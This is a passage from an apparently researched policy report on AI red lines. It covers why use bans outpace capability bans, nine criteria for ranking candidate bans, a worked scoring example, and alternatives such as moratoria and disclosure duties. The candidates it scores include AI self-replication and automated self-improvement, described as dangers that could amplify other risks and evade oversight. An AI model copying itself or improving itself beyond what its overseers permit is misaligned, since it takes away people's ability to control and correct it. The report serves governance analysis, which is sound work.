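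The nuclear red line appears to have been far easier to agree on partly because the Geneva talks sought a stronger commitment than Biden and Xi did. States had already accepted in 2019 that humans must always remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons, and the previous review conference reaffirmed this principle, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. Governments have therefore stated principles on both subjects but have no binding AI-specific ban on either.

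The number of parties also matters, since two leaders can agree on a sentence more easily than 128 governments can find wording that none of them will block. But this can't be the main reason, because the United States had accepted the nuclear line and was still among the countries that resisted in Geneva. At the earlier conference, it had also said that it preferred a non-binding text on autonomous weapons.

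The better explanation is what each side would have to give up. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains much by letting software launch a nuclear weapon, and a mistaken launch by either could destroy both. The nuclear statement therefore only required the two leaders to promise something they probably intended to do anyway. Autonomous drones, however, are useful in ordinary fighting because they can keep attacking when the enemy jams their radio links, and one operator can send out many at a time. A state that gave them up while its rivals kept them could lose battles.

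Supporters of a ban could leave the consensus process and write a treaty among willing states, as governments did with anti-personnel mines. They would get a clearer text sooner, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and those most likely to use the weapons would probably stay out.

### Whether governments adopt the bans they can define and police

A common explanation for these results is that governments adopt use bans because legislators can define the offence and officials can catch offenders. Banning a capability requires a test, a pass mark and access to the model. The mapping gives some support to this explanation, since use bans are more common and more often binding.

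Governments have not always banned the uses of AI that are easiest to define and police. The EU banned social scoring, although regulators have to assess it case by case. Breaking into computers is one of the best-defined offences on any list of red lines, but the researchers found no AI-specific prohibition on offensive cyber capabilities, perhaps because legislators thought existing hacking laws were enough. Autonomous weapons are at least as clearly defined as social scoring, yet more than ten years of talks have not produced a ban. The EU also banned nudification apps, even though many of the sites are hard for authorities to reach.

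Two other factors explain more. The first is whether existing law offers a starting point. The researchers found that prohibitions are most common where criminal law or online safety rules provided one, which is why many cover children's safety and few cover loss of control. The second is who would have to stop doing something. Hardly anyone with influence wanted to keep nudification apps, whereas police forces wanted face recognition and several armies want autonomous weapons. A clear definition helps a ban pass, but it does not overcome opposition from those who understand what would be banned.

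The choice of jurisdictions also skews the count towards prohibitions on use. None of the twenty is home to a developer of the most advanced models. Kenya can punish someone who uses a model to defraud voters, but it cannot easily stop a company in California from training one. The EU is large enough to set conditions for selling a model there, which may be why it could demand safeguards from the makers of image generators.

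Campaigners reply that use bans miss the risks they fear most, and judging by the mapping, they are largely right. Penalties after the fact cannot stop an epidemic. The EU's 2026 ban shows the same weakness, though on a scale that society could survive. According to Entrevue, Grok had helped produce millions of sexualised images before legislators acted.

Their reply overlooks that governments have addressed dangerous capabilities to some extent, mostly through duties instead of bans. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test them against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents, and the AI Office can fine those that do not. Outside the EU, the researchers found only one binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, South Korea's, which they list among the binding provisions in one place but leave out of their summary.

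A law on biological weapons could follow the second part of the nudification ban. It could forbid companies from releasing a general-purpose model "without reasonable safety measures" to stop it from giving detailed help with a pathogen. This would build on existing weapons law and apply before anyone misused the model. It would also leave scientists some room to work, unlike a ban on the underlying knowledge.

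The same words would need a much stricter meaning for pathogens, though. Safeguards that stop 99.9 per cent of a million attempts to make an intimate image prevent a great deal of harm. But if 1,000 people tried to get help with a pathogen, equally effective safeguards would be expected to let one through, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

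## Ranking the candidates: the criteria compared and a worked example

The EU banned nudification apps within nine months, while governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can kill people, for more than a decade without banning them. Ranking candidates like these requires deciding how much weight to give the severity of a harm relative to the chance of agreeing on a ban. Scientists, campaigners, companies and governments have weighed the two differently, and few have explained how.

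### Nine criteria and where they conflict

The cases from 2024 to 2026 used nine criteria in total. The table shows who used each one, either by name or in explaining their choices.

| Criterion | What it asks | Who used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | How bad is the harm? | World Economic Forum, Global Call, OpenAI, both papers on risk thresholds |
| Irreversibility | Can anyone undo the harm? | OpenAI, The Future Society |
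| Clarity | Can people tell what the line forbids? | World Economic Forum, Global Call, London workshop |
| Verifiability | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Survey of 166 experts, Global Call, London workshop; OpenAI asks only whether it can measure the danger itself |
| Enforceability | Can anyone impose a consequence? | Survey of 166 experts, Global Call |
| Universality | Does the line hold in every country and context? | World Economic Forum, Global Call, survey of 166 experts |
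| Political feasibility | Will the people who have to agree do so? | London workshop, CeSIA's research agenda |
| Cost of the ban | What useful things would it stop? | CeSIA's research agenda, Koessler and colleagues |
| Time left | How soon will someone cross the line? | CeSIA's research agenda, the 2026 statement on self-improvement |

Nobody used all nine criteria. The Beijing scientists published five red lines without listing any criteria, and governments have mostly shown theirs through what they were willing to give up. Cost gets little attention, which is a weakness because opponents of a ban are likely to raise it first.

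The list of criteria could also include how well a red line would perform in different futures. CFG, the think tank that proposed interim thresholds, assessed twenty AI policy options for Europe against five possible futures, as well as on urgency, political tractability and implementation difficulty. None of the red-line cases included such a test. A line that depends on American and Chinese inspectors working together, for example, would do well in a future of cooperation and badly in an arms race.

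Several criteria conflict. For example, a more exact line is easier to check but may track the danger less closely. AI researchers described this specification problem in interviews about AI self-improvement. One of them, quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule cannot use judgment, but everyone can see whether the regulator has applied it.

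The enforceability and cost criteria can conflict. Some of the same researchers thought that enforcing a limit on self-improvement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. If a panel rates a line high on enforceability because inspectors could monitor every large computer, it should also count that monitoring under cost.

The measures people most want are often less feasible. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy in 2024. The experts considered the most desirable options, such as more citizen participation, less probable and less feasible. If the same is true of red lines, a panel that weights feasibility heavily will tend to choose the lines that matter least to its members.

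Waiting has its own trade-off, which Ojanen and colleagues discuss as the Collingridge dilemma. The risks of a technology are hard to forecast until people use it widely, and by then it is hard to regulate. CeSIA pointed to the same dilemma when it warned against drawing red lines too early or too late.

### From a list of ideas to a ranking

A group can start by listing candidates openly, so members can add any the organisers missed. Each member then scores the candidates in private, before a senior or persuasive colleague can influence the result. The group looks at the spread of scores, discusses the reasons and scores again. This is the Delphi method, although in many versions members never meet and exchange only written comments.

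Saeri and colleagues ran their study of 24 AI risks this way, with rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Another round helps when two people have read a definition differently, but it helps less when they disagree about values, such as whether the companies that supply computing power should be responsible for what others do with it.

The ranking also depends on how the question is asked. By average severity, the five worst risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5, so their exact order means very little. When the experts instead chose the three risks that most concerned them, the risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth, up from twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may be due to who answered, since experts rated severity only in areas they knew, but everyone could vote on all 24 risks.

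Ojanen and colleagues asked respondents to rank items in the first round of their Policy Delphi, a method for mapping disagreement instead of reducing it. They dropped ranking questions from the second round because respondents found some of them difficult and thought many options were equally important. For red lines, it makes sense to have members score each candidate separately and to accept ties.

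A looser alternative is to consult experts but leave the final decision to the people drafting the list. Raman and colleagues took feedback from a roundtable and a workshop, but note that the participants do not necessarily endorse the recommendations. This approach is quicker, but readers cannot tell how many of the experts would have chosen the same thresholds.

Once a panel has scored the candidates, it needs a rule for combining the scores. British officials compare policy options in a similar way, and the government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* supplements its main appraisal manual. The most familiar rule is a weighted sum, in which the panel multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds the results. Another is a minimum requirement, which removes any candidate that scores too low on one criterion, however well it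 does on the others. A panel can also wait to assign weights until it has set out how each option performs on each criterion, a step that has its own chapter in *Multi-criteria analysis*, an older British government manual.

### Five candidates, three rules

The following illustrative example scores five candidates from 1 to 5 on four of the criteria. A higher score means a stronger case for a red line.

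A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons gets 5 for clarity because a person either made the launch decision or did not. It gets only 2 for verifiability because states keep their command systems secret. Undisclosed impersonation of humans is easy to test for but usually does limited harm. Uplift for biological weapons could be catastrophic, and governments already prohibit the weapons, but "uplift" is hard to define. Self-replication gets middling scores, while self-improvement gets 5 for severity and 2 for everything else.

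| Candidate | Severity | Clarity | Verifiability | Feasibility | Equal weights | Severity 0.55, others 0.15 each | Verifiability of at least 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear launch | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.40 | Removed |
| Undisclosed impersonation | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.50 | 2.90 | Kept |
| Biological-weapons uplift | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.50 | 4.10 | Kept |
| Self-replication | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.55 | Kept |
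| Self-improvement | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.75 | 3.65 | Removed |

With equal weights, severity counts for only a quarter of the result, because the other three criteria concern how easy a ban would be to write, check or pass. This is why a chatbot that poses as a human ties with help for a biological attack.

With the second set of weights, self-improvement rises from last place to third and impersonation falls to last. Self-improvement scores one point higher than self-replication on severity and one point lower on each of the other three criteria. It now ranks above self-replication because a point of severity is worth 0.55, while a point on each of the other three is worth 0.45 combined. Using these weights means assuming that a panel would accept a ban that is vaguer, harder to check and less popular in order to address a slightly graver danger.

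If the three criteria other than severity share the remaining weight equally, nuclear launch ranks first and biological weapons second whenever severity has a weight above 0.25. Self-improvement ranks above impersonation when the severity weight is above 0.4, and above self-replication when it is above 0.5. Panel members who prefer severity weights of 0.3 and 0.6 can therefore agree on the top two without settling the exact weights, and argue only about the rest.

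No set of weights would put self-improvement first, because it does not outscore nuclear launch or biological weapons on any criterion. The organisations that asked governments in September 2026 to limit self-improvement before anything else would have to defend different scores or add a criterion. Urgency, meaning how little time is left, is the obvious one to add, but it might not be enough. If self-improvement scored 5 for urgency and biological weapons scored 3, self-improvement would total 16 and biological weapons 17.

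The campaigners' better argument is that self-improvement makes the other dangers worse. In 18 of the 25 interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, researchers saw automated AI research as amplifying all other AI risks. A weighted sum doesn't capture this effect because it scores each candidate separately. A panel could account for it by scoring the other candidates twice, once with limits on self-improvement and once without.

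The third rule removes nuclear launch, the winner under both sets of weights, because it is one point short on verifiability. Under this rule, no amount of severity can make up for a ban that outsiders cannot check. It would be better to require verifiability only where someone has a strong reason to cheat. A company that secretly automated its research could overtake its rivals, so a limit on self-improvement needs some form of inspection. But a government gains little by letting software start a nuclear war, and Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear launch without any inspections.

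The requirement could also exclude about half of the existing legal prohibitions on uses in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, because those prohibitions don't specify how to detect a breach.

### How scoring can go wrong

A panel can double count without noticing when its criteria overlap. The London groups treated political feasibility, measurement and clarity as requirements for enforceability, so a panel that scored all four would count the same strengths twice. Severity and irreversibility also overlap, because people tend to consider a harm worse if nobody can undo it. Suppose the panel in the example added irreversibility and gave each candidate the same score as for severity. With five equal weights, biological weapons would rise to 3.8, while impersonation would drop to 3.2 and share last place with self-improvement, even though the panel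 had added no new information.

Candidates can overlap. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If people can vote for only a few items, the overlap may split the votes for this danger between the two categories. If they score every item, the danger may appear twice near the top of the ranking and look like two separate priorities.

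A scale of 1 to 5 also hides how much harms differ. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, the third level of physical harm was 1 to 99 casualties, the fourth was up to a million deaths, and the fifth was more than a million. One step can mean thousands of times as many victims, but a weighted sum counts every step equally. Before scoring, a panel should agree on what each number means and consider setting minimum requirements for dangers that an average would understate.

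Members can also score strategically. Suppose nine of ten members give biological weapons the scores in the table, while the tenth, who wants self-replication to rank higher, gives biological weapons 1 on every criterion. With equal weights, the average for biological weapons falls from 3.5 to 3.25, level with self-replication. If the panel used the median (the middle score) for each criterion, one extreme vote would change nothing, though a large enough bloc could still move the median. Private scoring protects junior members from pressure but hides exaggeration, so the panel should require written reasons. It should also settle the weights before anyone sees the scores, or members may pick the weights that make their favourite win.

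Honest scores can also be skewed. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about the risks in their own field. A panel with four virologists and one nuclear specialist might rate biological weapons higher than a panel with the opposite mix.

### Whether a ban is the right tool

All these rules assume that the candidates should be banned. ARTICLE 19 (2024), an international organisation that defends freedom of expression, supports red lines but questions whether demanding a ban is always the best approach, warning that an open campaign for a red line can backfire. Its report on AI red lines deals mainly with biometric surveillance, especially police use of facial recognition, and draws on expert meetings and interviews with civil society groups.

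According to *ARTICLE 19's AI technologies*, a summary of the organization's position, red lines are needed where risks to human rights cannot be mitigated or where power imbalances may become severely entrenched. The first condition resembles the definition in the survey of 166 experts, which treats a red line as something unacceptable regardless of mitigations. It suggests that a panel should score the harm that would remain after milder measures, not the harm expected without any measures.

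Saeri and colleagues found that when experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years fell from about 17 to 7 per cent for competitive dynamics, and from about 22 to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities. These figures suggest that a ban could reduce risk more for dangerous capabilities, where more risk remains after mitigation. But the researchers did not ask which measures would work, so their results do not show that a ban would succeed where the mitigations fell short.

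The condition on power has no clear place among the nine criteria. A face recognition system that never made a mistake could still help a government find and intimidate its critics. This is why ARTICLE 19 advises campaigners not to rely only on the argument that the technology is inaccurate. Manufacturers can reduce the errors, and a ban based on them would then lose its justification.

Campaigners have several other tools, which they can combine with a demand for a ban. The table sums up the strengths and risks that ARTICLE 19 describes.

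| Tool | Main strength | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban in law | Draws the clearest line | Exemptions can empty it, and a later legislature can repeal it |
| Moratorium, a temporary halt | Gives people time to debate and study the harm | May have the same exemptions as a ban |
| Court case under existing law | Can stop a particular use without a new law | The court may rule that existing law is sufficient |
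| Pressure on companies | Can stop a product quickly and at its source | The company can change its mind, or stop sales in only one country |
| Duty to disclose government purchases | Allows debate before anyone uses the technology | Does not stop the purchase by itself |

The group ECNL (2024) lists six strategies against biometric surveillance, including filing lawsuits, working with investors and collecting evidence.

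Facial recognition shows how these tools work in practice. San Francisco banned its use by city departments in 2019, and several other American cities followed. Some of their bans also cover technology donated by companies, which police could still accept if only purchases were banned. Other cities have since reversed their bans. In Brazil, which had no general ban, a São Paulo court found that the company ViaQuatro had broken data protection rules.

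ARTICLE 19 reports that some campaigners avoid calling for a ban because the government has already invested in the technology and might respond with a law that permits it. One said that such a call can be "the end of the conversation". The choice between a ban and a moratorium therefore depends on the country as well as the danger. A moratorium may be the better first demand where officials are undecided, but it could waste time where a legislature is ready to pass a ban.

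Company promises may not apply abroad. When Amazon and Microsoft promised to stop or pause sales of facial recognition to state bodies, ARTICLE 19 objected that the promises covered only one country. It wants bans to cover exports too. A red line on biological weapons could have the same gap if a developer withheld a model at home but released it abroad.

The best tool varies among the five candidates in the example. A ban suits nuclear launch, since a single safeguard failure could be fatal and the ban would have few drawbacks. A duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine would achieve most of what people want from a ban on impersonation. For biological weapons, the best tool is a rule on safeguards before release, and for self-replication it is a ban that exempts approved copies.

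Self-improvement is the hardest case, but a panel can use the same scoring to compare two tools for it: the general limit in the example and a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model for AI research. The general limit scored 5 for severity and 2 on each of the other criteria. The wait might get 3 for severity, because it would only slow the process, 4 for clarity, and 3 each for verifiability and feasibility. With equal weights, the wait scores higher, at 3.25 to 2.75. If severity has a weight of 0.55, the general limit scores higher, at 3.65 to 3.15.

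That second result is misleading, because the 5 measures how dangerous self-improvement is, not how much of that danger the limit would prevent. A limit that nobody can define or check might prevent very little. If the panel scored both tools on the harm they would prevent and lowered the general limit from 5 to 3, the wait would win under either set of weights.
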